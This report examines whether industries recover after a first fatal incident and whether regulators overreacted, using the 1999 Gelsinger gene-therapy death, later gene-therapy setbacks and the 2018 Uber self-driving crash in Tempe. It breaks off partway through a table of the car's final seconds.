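# Do industries recover from regulatory overreaction after a first fatal incident?

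## How to tell overreaction from a proportionate response

New technologies sometimes kill people while their makers are still learning to run them safely. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial of gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Officials stopped work after both deaths. Episodes like these are behind the claim that one early death can set an industry back for years, and that good behaviour beforehand can prevent this. The claim matters now for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because it bears on what a developer gains by taking care before anything goes wrong.

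Evidence can address two parts of the question. The first is whether industries get back to where they were after a first fatal incident, and how long that takes. A first fatal incident here means the first death that people widely attribute to a new technology, even if the technology played some part in an earlier death. The second part is whether preparation softened the regulatory reaction, meaning the halts, bans, new rules and penalties that officials imposed because of the incident. Preparation could be self-regulation, in which firms or their trade bodies set and police safety standards without legal compulsion, or advance rules, which are binding government rules made before the first death. The literature also calls advance rules preemptive rules.

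Some of the reactions may have been proportionate or too weak, though people who make the claim usually assume they were overreactions.

### What makes a reaction an overreaction

The political scientist Moshe Maor has written most of the recent theory on policy overreaction. Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines it as a policy that imposes social costs, objective or perceived, without producing benefits to offset them. Because perceived costs count, whether a response is an overreaction is partly a matter of interpretation. A slightly more definite version works better for comparing industries. It defines an overreaction as a response whose costs exceed its safety benefits, judged both by what officials could know then and by what anyone learned later.

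Suppose a patient dies in a trial, nobody knows why, and a regulator stops every trial that uses the same technique. Six months later, investigators trace the death to one clinic's dosing error. The halt was wasteful in hindsight but may still have been the right decision given what was known at the time. Hindsight also distorts how people remember the original situation. *The Inconvenient Public*, a chapter on product liability from the US National Academies, describes how, after an accident, an injured user finds it obvious that the maker could have improved the design or the warnings, while the maker finds it just as obvious what the user should have seen. Both sides presumably judge regulators with the same hindsight.

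The harm done by a regulatory response includes the benefits it prevents. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, fault the precautionary principle (hold a technology back until someone shows it to be safe) for usually ignoring the risks of going without the technology. If self-driving cars turn out safer than human drivers, a long halt will lead to road deaths that nobody will trace to the halt. Marchant and Stevens accept, though, that the case for precaution in advance is much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so the same delay could be an overreaction in one field and proportionate in another.

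A deeper objection is that the public may want risk rules to do more than save lives and money. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that regulating risk also means choosing between contested cultural visions, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this choice. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) noted in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that people care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and within their power to influence, which multiplying probability by harm leaves out. It seems reasonable, then, for officials to be stricter about the risk of death to a pedestrian on a public road, who never consented to it, than about an equal risk that a patient accepted. Costs still matter, though, and a reaction that provides neither safety nor anything else the public values is still an overreaction.

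### Measuring recovery against what would have happened anyway

An industry has recovered when its activity (trials, miles driven, sales, licences) returns to its level before the incident, or when a working product arrives. Researchers can usually find data on this, but it is harder to work out how the industry would have developed without the reaction.

How many trials a regulatory response prevents depends on what would have happened without the death. In an invented example, a field runs 100 trials a year and has been growing by 20 per cent annually. A patient dies, officials step in, the count drops to 70, and three years after the death it is back at 100. The field has returned to its earlier level, but if its growth had continued it would have been running about 173 trials by then, so it is still about 42 per cent short. If instead the field was a fad that investors were already leaving,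 and the count would have fallen to 70 and returned to 100 without the death, the observed numbers would be the same but the response would have prevented no trials.

Whether a halt was an overreaction also depends on how many people would have died without it. That number is often zero or one, so it is nearly impossible to estimate from a single industry.

A slump after a death can have at least four causes. Regulation may be responsible, or investors may pull out. Frightened volunteers, passengers or customers may stay away from something perfectly legal. Or the technology may not have been ready, which could explain both the death and the slump. Kasperson and colleagues list such knock-on effects separately: lasting attitudes, lost sales, political pressure, new regulation, higher insurance and liability costs, and damage to other technologies. Their main example is the 1979 accident at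 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation release was unlikely to kill anyone, yet they attributed to the accident ruinous losses for the plant's owner, stricter rules, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition. The fall in reactor output alone would not show which of these factors caused it.

The possible causes of a slump can be separated, but only imperfectly. If regulation caused it, the slump should fall mainly on the firms that the halt covered and end soon after officials lift it. If investors or the public caused it, firms in places with no new rules should suffer too. If the technology wasn't ready, progress should be slow even where the law, funding and customers were all in place. The death cannot have caused a slump that began before it. The causes also affect one another. Investors may leave because they expect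 new rules, which makes regulation partly responsible for a loss that no rule directly imposed, or because they learned something true about the product from the accident.

### Why a death moves policy

Road crashes and ordinary medicines kill people every day without changing any law. Political scientists explain why some deaths do change laws with the idea of a focusing event, a sudden calamity that draws the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often leads them to press for solutions. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines four kinds: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list several earthquakes with the policy changes they triggered, but note that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had as much influence on state policy. In his model, attention depends on media coverage and the scope of the disaster as well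 as on damage and deaths, so a single death with heavy coverage can draw more attention than a larger toll with little.

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein offer an explanation for the coverage in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid event makes a danger easy to picture, and people voice concern about it. Others who know little about the danger take those statements as evidence (an informational cascade), and still others go along because they would lose approval if they voiced doubt (a reputational cascade). Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, which prompts more statements. Some activists, companies or officials, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", try to start such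 cascades on purpose.

Kuran and Sunstein think that cascades can be useful, because a campaign can force a neglected problem into the open. They worry about cases such as Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, where they think a scare produced harmful policy. They would give civil servants more insulation from mass demands for new rules, and the public an easily accessible scientific database on risks. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact intentionally, to pander or to claim credit, and that such policies can at times be effective.

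The "regulatory ratchet" is the idea that rules tighten after accidents and rarely loosen once public attention fades. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's version, which is nearly a deductive argument. Every field has a big failure from time to time. If each one brings stricter rules, and quiet periods never bring looser ones, rules can only get stricter. Officials also have little incentive to loosen rules, since an official who does takes the blame for the next death and gets little credit if nobody dies.

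The ratchet is too simple a description of how governments behave, though. The Incidental Economist accepts Hanson's logic but rejects the premise, because industries capture their regulators, some administrations let enforcement slacken, and technology changes until a static rule covers little. Finance is the blog's example of rules that weakened over decades. The ratchet does seem to explain why agencies seldom review their past rules. *Regulatory Policy: What Role for Retrospective Analysis and Review* compares two American agencies and finds that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, regularly examines how its past rules turned out, while the Environmental Protection Agency rarely does. Many of the existing studies count only a rule's costs or only its benefits, and a government that never compares the two is unlikely to discover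 that it overreacted.

### The opposite worry

Officials have often done too little until people died. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got its modern powers over drug safety this way. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, most of the arguments about replacing the weak 1906 drug law were over by 1937, but the bill had stalled in Congress. Then a company sold a liquid antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress passed the new law in 1938, after a five-year delay. The FDA's own history describes this as "neither the first nor the last time" that such a bill passed only after a drug disaster.

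It is hard to call the 1938 drug law an overreaction, because Congress had failed to act in 1933 and the drafters had most of the law ready before the deaths. There were also early signs of trouble at ValuJet before one of its airliners crashed in Florida in 1996, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration admitted that the agency had been slow to respond to them. Brookings' *Perspective on Airline Safety Deregulation Increases Risk* partly defends the agency, noting that the signs were far from clear and that ValuJet was then a favourite of Wall Street.

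Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all. Maor's 2019 article on deliberate responses suggests that leaders who hold back to avoid blame may later overreact on purpose. If that happens often, a harsh reaction to a first death may result more from the years of inaction before it than from the death itself, and the case for setting rules in advance is stronger.

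### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the industries comparable.

1. What rules were in force before the death? Gene therapy and self-driving cars started from very different places. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study from George Washington University, contrasts the FDA's central control of gene therapy with the spread of authority over automated vehicles among federal, state and local bodies.
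2. Did the halt cover one firm, a technique, or the whole field? This depends partly on the answer above. The FDA can issue a clinical hold, an order that stops a human trial from starting or continuing, and can do so for many trials at once. No single office has that reach over cars.
3. How long did it last? The formal halt and the slump need separate dates, because either can outlive the other.
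4. Which measure shows recovery? Trials may return years before any treatment works, and one surviving firm may bring out a product after its rivals have quit.
5. What did officials later undo? A rule that a calmer government repeals is some evidence of overreaction. A rule that survives proves less than it seems to, given how seldom agencies look back.

Even good answers to all five would leave a problem with the choice of cases. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin complained in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars routinely assert that new regulation follows tragedy. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) take up the complaint in *Recalibrating risk* and concede that their own studies, of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, mostly cover cases where rules did change afterwards. They name crises that did not produce significant change, perhaps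 including American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and a major rule that no crisis preceded, the Acid Rain Program of 1990. *Policy Shock*, the book in which that chapter appears, describes government responses ranging from cosmetic gestures that cover inaction to tighter standards.

The bias is worse for the question of recovery. People write histories of gene therapy and commercial drones because those industries exist. A technology that disappeared after one accident leaves fewer companies, statistics and historians, so choosing cases from surviving industries favours the answer "yes". Passenger airships never came back after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, but hardly anyone counts them as an industry that failed to recover, partly because long-range aeroplanes were about to take their passengers anyway. The definition of a first fatal incident also skews the sample, since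 it covers only deaths that people widely attribute to a technology and so leaves out those that drew little attention. This report includes nuclear power as a check on the first bias, but one failure and four surviving industries are no basis for estimating a recovery rate.

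## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999

Gene therapy is the easiest of the industries to study, because one agency could stop a trial overnight and researchers have counted the trials since 1989. Those counts only partly support the best-known story of overreaction, in which one volunteer's death halted the field for a decade.

### Oversight before the death

Biologists asked for limits on genetic engineering before any government imposed them. In 1974, soon after learning to splice DNA from different organisms, a group of leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year, and in February 1975 scientists worked out safety principles at a conference at Asilomar, California. According to the Institute of Medicine's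 *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the committee turned those principles into guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. Some officials argued unsuccessfully for issuing them as formal regulations, and members of Congress introduced bills to the same end, but none passed. The guidelines therefore applied only to institutions that took NIH money for this kind of research.

Losing NIH money was a serious threat to an academic, though. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene transfer on two patients in Italy and Israel without the committee's approval. NIH barred him from its funding, and he lost his post as department chair the next year. By 1985 the committee's experts had written more than 100 questions for anyone proposing to put genes into people. The committee approved the first such study three years later.

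The FDA treats gene therapies as biological drugs, so nobody could legally start a human trial without its permission. The field also had something close to self-regulation, because scientists had largely written the guidelines that NIH enforced through its grants.

Officials reduced the oversight role of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the years before Gelsinger's death. *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a report by an NIH working group, explains why. By 1995 the committee had recommended 113 trials for approval, the dangers people had first feared had not appeared, and its review of every trial duplicated the FDA's work. NIH gave the FDA the main responsibility for reviewing trials in 1995 and proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After public resistance, NIH kept the committee but removed its power to approve trials in 1997.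 The committee then discussed only about one trial in ten, and researchers could enrol patients before the discussion. The change mainly reduced openness, because the committee had reviewed safety data in public and the FDA did so in confidence.

### The Pennsylvania trial

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood properly. Without a liver transplant, about half of the children born with the disorder reach age five. Gelsinger controlled it with a low-protein diet and drugs, but fell into a coma in December 1998. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* gives a detailed account of the trial Gelsinger joined in 1999.

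James Wilson, who directed the Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to put a working OTC gene into patients' liver cells. The vector that carried the gene was an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. Researchers had deleted two of its genes so that it could not reproduce. The Phase I trial tested the treatment's safety, not whether it worked. Eighteen adults took part in six groups, at doses rising from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight.

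The choice of adults with mild disease was contentious from the start. The researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain, but changed their minds partly because a healthy adult can consent more freely than the parents of a dying child, and partly because side effects are hard to spot in a baby who is already dying. The advisory committee approved the plan in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Some members had objected to using volunteers who were barely ill and to infusing so much virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to the liver, reasoning that the virus would end up there anyway, but nobody told the committee about the change.

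On 13 September 1999, Gelsinger became the second volunteer to receive the highest dose, 38 trillion virus particles infused through a catheter into the artery that feeds the liver. About 18 hours later he became confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any of the first 17 volunteers. Clots formed throughout his bloodstream, several organs failed, and he died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion.

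The dose had apparently filled the receptors on Gelsinger's liver cells and spread to the rest of the body, since the autopsy and later tests found the virus in the spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow. His immune system reacted severely, releasing large amounts of signalling proteins such as interleukin-6 into the blood. Disabling the virus's ability to reproduce had not prevented this, because the trigger was probably its protein shell. It is still unclear why the other volunteer on the same dose had only a brief rise in interleukin-6. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment in which researchers mixed the virus with blood taken from Gelsinger before the infusion and added the mixture to immune cells, which released very large amounts of interleukin-6. Something already in Gelsinger's blood may have made the dose lethal, and doctors in 1999 probably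 had no way to screen for it.

### What investigators alleged

The Washington Post reported the death on 29 September, and federal inspectors soon found problems with how the trial had been run. Gelsinger's liver function on the day of the infusion was below the minimum that the trial's rules required. Some earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require stopping the trial, but the researchers had continued it and had not promptly told the FDA. They had also changed the protocol several times without notifying the agency and had not tightened the entry criteria as agreed. The consent process left out the earlier volunteers' side effects and the deaths of monkeys that had received the vector.

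The monkey deaths are weaker evidence than they sound, because the monkeys that died had received roughly 15 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and monkeys on a dose like his showed only minor liver effects. Penn maintained that nobody could have foreseen his death from the science of the time. But the monkeys died of clotting and liver failure, which resembles what happened to Gelsinger, and the research team concluded in 2003 that the vector's toxicity rises steeply with dose. A volunteer deciding whether to join would surely have wanted to know about the monkey deaths.

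Wilson's financial interests made all this look worse. He and his family held 30 per cent of Genovo, a company he had helped to found. Genovo had the rights to market his discoveries and gave the institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form disclosed the financial interest in one sentence that gave no amounts, though most forms then disclosed less. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. Gelsinger's family sued and settled in 2000, and the researchers and their institutions settled the government's civil claims in 2005 without accepting them, so no court ruled on the allegations.

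The most damaging discovery was that researchers in other trials had not properly reported most serious adverse events to NIH. An adverse event is harm to a patient, whether or not anyone has shown that the treatment caused it, and NIH's guidelines told researchers to report such events immediately. In October 1999, NIH asked about 70 researchers who were using similar methods for their safety data. According to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, the late reports covered 691 serious events, 652 of which NIH had never seen before. Researchers had therefore reported 39 properly, or under 6 per cent.

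Many of the missing reports had gone to the FDA, which kept them confidential, and many researchers said they had thought that was enough. Most of the patients were already terminally ill, so a death was often weak evidence against the treatment. But Steinbrook records some deaths that deserved an earlier look. One centre had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of its first six participants died, and another had not promptly told NIH about two deaths in trials of a gene meant to grow new blood vessels. Gelsinger's death was the first to be widely attributed to gene therapy, but the treatment may have caused earlier ones. The advisory committee already knew that reporting was a problem. On 2 and 3 September 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died, it agreed that researchers should not mark adverse event reports as confidential.

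### How far the halt reached

Officials halted very little gene therapy research. The FDA put the Pennsylvania trial on clinical hold as soon as it learned of the death. In October 1999 it also put on hold two Schering-Plough liver cancer trials that, like the Pennsylvania trial, sent a high dose of adenovirus into the liver. It alerted the sponsors of other trials that infused adenovirus into blood vessels and asked them to add suitable wording to their consent forms. About a quarter of the 372 trials registered with NIH used adenoviruses, so a halt to all adenovirus trials would have affected about 90. The advisory committee reviewed the safety data and recommended that this research continue with greater caution.

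In January 2000, after several inspections, the FDA shut down every trial at Wilson's institute. Penn had more than 3,900 studies of human subjects under way, and the FDA left the others alone. Penn at first hoped to reopen the gene therapy programme, but gave up in May 2000, confined the institute to laboratory and animal work, and closed it in 2002. The FDA also took the unusual step of trying to disqualify Wilson from testing experimental drugs on people. Under the 2005 settlement, Penn paid $517,496, and Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial, or to take part in human research without restrictions, until February 2010. Because Wilson had already been out of human research since January 2000, the exclusion lasted about ten years, by far the longest penalty anyone received.

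Most of the field-wide measures concerned information. In March 2000 the FDA and NIH announced a monitoring plan, which required sponsors to show the FDA how they would oversee their trials, and a series of safety symposia where researchers would share data publicly. The agencies also increased inspections, and in 2004 they opened a public database of trials that also accepted reports of harm. The NIH working group recommended in July 2000 that no patient enter a trial until the advisory committee had finished its review, and NIH changed the order of review that year. It did not restore the committee's power to approve trials. Three members of the working group wanted regulators to publish data on every serious event as soon as they reasonably could, and wrote that if oversight had to err, it should be towards protecting patients "too much". NIH moved the other way in December 2000 when,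 according to the trade body BIO, it proposed counting only events that were unexpected and possibly linked to the product. Congress held hearings but took no further action.

It is hard to call this an overreaction. The holds applied to trials that shared either the suspected cause of death or the suspected misconduct, and the general rules mainly made researchers report what they already knew. Some harms were less visible. Mello, Studdert and Brennan, cited by Steinbrook, predicted that lawsuits would push ethics boards toward more legalistic reviews that would help neither patients nor science. NIH cut back the committee's reviews of individual trials after the Institute of Medicine's 2014 report and ended them in 2019. By then the FDA had two more decades of experience with the technology, so ending them is only weak evidence that the reviews had been excessive in 2000.

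### The leukaemia cases

The next setback came in Paris, where doctors were treating children born almost without defences against infection because of an inherited immune deficiency called SCID-X1. They took blood-forming stem cells from each child, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and put the cells back. Retroviruses insert their genes into a cell's DNA, so all the cell's descendants inherit the repair. The first report of success came in 2000, but by the end of 2002 two of the first ten children had developed an illness resembling leukaemia. The virus had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can drive cancer, and switched it on. *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* reports that 5 of 20 patients eventually fell ill, two to six years after treatment, and *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that one of the five died.

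In January 2003 the FDA put a hold on trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. It convened its advisers in February and eased the hold in April. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* (Saraswat, Soni and colleagues, 2009) also describes this sequence. European regulators halted similar trials. The FDA's hold was wider than those of 1999 in one respect, because it covered a technique wherever it was used, including places where nobody had broken a rule. That made sense because the danger came from how retroviruses work.

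Patients also stood to lose more from this halt. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) described severe immune deficiencies as the only diseases in which gene therapy had shown lasting, clinically meaningful benefit. It quotes the American and European gene therapy societies, which asked people to compare the risk with the imperfect alternatives, such as transplants from half-matched donors. Of these halts, this one is the best candidate for an overreaction, because the FDA had paused the most successful branch of the field. But officials in January 2003 could not know how many more children would fall ill, and more did. Three months looks short for a risk that turned out to affect a quarter of the patients treated.

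### Did the field collapse?

The usual source for trial numbers is a worldwide database kept by *The Journal of Gene Medicine*. Edelstein and colleagues, who compiled it, gave these yearly counts of newly approved trials:

| Year | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trials | 66 | 51 | 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

The slowdown in new gene therapy trials has been attributed to Gelsinger's death, the later leukaemia cases and regulators' temporary holds. The number of new trials halved between its 1999 peak and 2003, but 1999 was an exceptional year, with nearly twice as many trials as 1998. In both 2000 and 2001, when the reaction to Gelsinger's death was strongest, researchers started more trials than the 1997 to 1999 average of about 85. The steep fall came in 2002 and 2003. Most of 2002 had passed before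 the leukaemia cases became widely known, and biotechnology shares had been falling since 2000, so reduced investment probably explains part of the fall.

The low of 53 is also uncertain. The yearly counts add up to 790, but the database held 918 trials by the end of January 2004, so about one in seven trials is missing from the counts. The compilers also revise their numbers as they find more trials, and the most recent years are the most likely to be incomplete. By the time Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues used the database for *Gene therapies development* (2017), the figure for 1999 had risen to 117. They found 120 new trials in 2008, a dip between 2009 and 2012, and a record 163 in 2015.

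Roughly 110 new trials a year began from 2004 through 2011. Hanna and colleagues counted 2,335 trials to the end of 2015, of which 521 began in 2012 or later. That leaves 1,814 by the end of 2011, or 896 more than the database held at the start of 2004. The true average must be lower than 110, because some of those 896 were older trials that the compilers had missed, but it is very unlikely to have been near 53. New trials probably recovered most of their earlier level by the middle of the decade and passed the old record in 2008, nine years after the death.

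The field's record looks worse when compared with its growth before Gelsinger's death. New trials grew by about 14 per cent a year between 1995 and 1999. At that rate there would have been about 380 new trials in 2008, and the actual number was two-thirds lower. This shortfall is the strongest figure supporting the view that the death set gene therapy back a decade, but it assumes that researchers would have kept finding things worth testing at the same pace. The evidence on the state of the vectors suggests they would not have.

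Trials don't appear to have moved abroad after Gelsinger's death, as they should have if the FDA's reaction was the main cause of the slowdown. The United States had 67 per cent of the trials in both the 2004 and 2015 counts, so its share of the trials added in between was also about two-thirds. However, European regulators became stricter too, and the database is more complete for the United States, where NIH publishes its records, than for countries such as France. The FDA received 55 applications to begin testing new gene therapy products in the fiscal year that ended in September 1999, about a fifth of all those it had received since 1989, which also suggests that the year of Gelsinger's death was the peak of a boom.

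Funding is harder to trace than trials. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* attributes a sharp decline in research grants to many problems, including immune reactions, deaths in trials and patchy regulation. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* reports that private investors lost interest when the promised treatments failed to appear and problems emerged, and that they returned from about 2012. It also says large drug companies had come to dismiss gene therapy as always five years away. Regulators alone could not have caused that kind of disappointment.

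### Regulation or unready vectors

Four years before Gelsinger died, an NIH panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed gene therapy. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the panel concluded that people had oversold the field's progress and that most trials were too poorly designed to answer basic questions. It told researchers to go back to studying the vectors, the target cells and the biology. By 2000, only three of the hundreds of trials started had reached Phase III, the large studies that normally come before approval. Even if the FDA had never stopped a trial, no gene therapy would have been close to ready for sale.

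Adenoviruses had particular problems in the liver. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* notes that their toxicity in animals had become apparent and that researchers were already trying to remove more of the viral genes. After the death, enthusiasm for using them in the liver fell sharply, but researchers kept using them elsewhere. Adenoviruses were the vector in 240 trials in the 2004 count and 517 in the 2015 count, accounting for about a fifth of the trials added in between. In 2003 China became the first country to approve a gene therapy, Gendicine, which uses an adenovirus to treat head and neck cancer. Scientists therefore abandoned the virus mainly where it had proved dangerous, which was an appropriate response to the accident.

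Wilson's own career took the same turn. In a statement on the 2005 settlement, Wilson said the preceding years had been devoted to "the discovery and design of new gene-transfer vectors". Wilson had just accepted a five-year extension of the bar and had reason to present the time as well spent, but the results support the claim. Wilson's laboratory found a series of new adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that don't usually make people ill and, despite the name, are unrelated to adenoviruses. One of them, AAV9, carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. The bar may have sped this work up by keeping a leading researcher out of the clinic, but Wilson might have done it anyway, and one career isn't enough evidence to tell.

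*20 Years of Legislation* (O'Sullivan, Philips and colleagues, 2022) dates the arrival of safer vectors to 2007 onwards and lists later successes in inherited blindness, haemophilia and blood cancers. The European Union licensed its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Its sales were poor evidence of recovery. Its maker sought about 1.1 million euros per patient, the French health authority declined to recommend it, and the licence lapsed in 2017. The first American approvals that the FDA described as gene therapies came in 2017, with Kymriah for leukaemia and Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness, neither of which used an adenovirus. Hanna and colleagues count an earlier one, Imlygic, a modified herpes virus that kills tumour cells.

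Measured by working products, recovery took 13 years in Europe and 18 in the United States. Most of the delay looks technical, since the formal halts lasted months and better vectors took years to develop. Regulation probably added some delay through slower reviews and nervous universities, but the available numbers are too coarse to show how much. The field later grew rapidly. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024) counted 3,900 trials by March 2023, about 1,560 more than at the end of 2015, or more than 200 a year.

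### The Sarepta deaths of 2025

By 2025 gene therapy was an established business, and the deaths that year tested how the FDA would treat a product already on the market. Sarepta Therapeutics sold Elevidys, which uses an adeno-associated virus to give patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy a shortened version of the muscle protein they lack. Duchenne mostly affects boys, destroys their muscles and usually kills them by early adulthood. The FDA had approved the drug in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, even though the drug had missed the main goal of its largest trial. Several children had already died after treatment with the same family of viruses, in a trial of another firm's muscle therapy from 2020 onwards.

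In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June it announced a second such death. Both patients had already lost the ability to walk. Such patients are generally older and heavier, so they receive more virus. Sarepta stopped shipping the drug for patients who could not walk. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure, in a Sarepta trial of an experimental therapy for a different muscle disease. That therapy used the same viral shell as Elevidys.

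On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, saying that it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could still walk and would keep supplying them. The FDA could put the company's related trials on clinical hold at once, and did, but forcing a licensed product off the market is a slower legal process, so the agency had started with a request. Three days later Sarepta agreed to pause shipments from the end of 22 July. On 28 July the FDA said that the company could resume them for patients who could walk, ending a pause of less than a week for that group, after concluding that the treatment had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure, the most prominent kind of warning on a drug label, and limited the drug to patients aged four and over who can walk.

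In both 1999 and 2025, the FDA stopped the product or trial involved and its closest relatives, but left the rest of the field running. The reactions differed most in length. Every trial at Wilson's institute closed for good, whereas most of Elevidys's remaining customers could order it again within days. One reason is that the FDA had no evidence of misconduct at Sarepta comparable to what it found at Penn. Another is that families of boys with Duchenne, who have few other options, campaigned to get Elevidys back. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of the FDA's gene therapy division, resigned shortly after the partial resumption and returned less than two weeks later. The Phase I trial at Penn, which offered its volunteers no benefit, had nobody to campaign for it. The quick resumption does not prove that the pause was an overreaction or that the FDA was right to end it, because the evidence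 that Elevidys works was thin and the agency was under pressure from both sides.

The effects on the company have outlasted the pause. In July 2026 Sarepta replaced its chief executive with Mike Severino, who had most recently led the gene-editing firm Tessera Therapeutics. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) describes declining Elevidys sales and emerging competitors. The narrower label must explain some of the decline, since it removed a whole group of patients, but wary doctors and families may have contributed too. Other firms have continued to win approval for gene therapies. In September 2026 the FDA approved Ultragenyx's Fayuvi for a rare inherited disease that had no approved therapy in the United States. *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the one-time treatment is priced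 at $3.9 million.

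## Self-driving cars after the Uber death in Tempe in 2018

Self-driving cars had no equivalent of the FDA. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, and a self-driving car is partly vehicle and partly driver. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the only state suspension was Arizona's suspension of Uber. The death is still blamed for the failure of the federal bills on self-driving cars and for setting the whole industry back.

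### The rules before the crash

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West* lists the order's few conditions: the developer's own staff or contractors had to run the car, a licensed driver had to be able to direct it if necessary, and the owner had to prove that it could pay for damage. Developers needed no permit. They also did not have to report their results, according to *Self-Driving Uber Fatality Could Complicate Regulations* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Dechert.

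Since 2014, California had required companies testing self-driving cars to hold permits, use trained operators, test first in controlled conditions and report each year how often the self-driving system disengaged. In December 2016 it cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars after one ran a red light. Ducey publicly welcomed the company to Arizona: "California may not want you, but we do."

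On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, Ducey signed a second order. It required developers testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met a few basic requirements, though the state had no process for checking. Developers that kept an operator in the car, including Uber, did not have to file anything.

Federal oversight was voluntary. NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, had published guidance in 2016 and 2017 that named 12 safety topics and encouraged developers to submit a self-assessment, which it did not evaluate. Its binding standards did not cover self-driving software, or even automatic emergency braking, so a developer could legally switch off the braking system that came with the car. The industry had its own guidelines for road tests, issued in 2015 by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They covered the training and oversight of operators but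 were also voluntary.

Congress was considering two bills. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved the AV START Act on 4 October. Both would have let NHTSA exempt many more vehicles from safety standards written for cars with human drivers. They would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design or performance of self-driving cars. In return, developers would have had to report to NHTSA on how they handled safety.

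### The last six seconds

Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Drivers had already died in Teslas using Autopilot, including one in Florida in 2016, but Autopilot only assists a human driver, who remains responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The account below is from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

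The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route with one operator aboard. At 9:58 p.m., Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk.

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and previous positions. If the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and because it kept changing her classification, it kept discarding the positions that showed she was moving across the road.

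| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car's systems did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown object; the software assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, also stationary |
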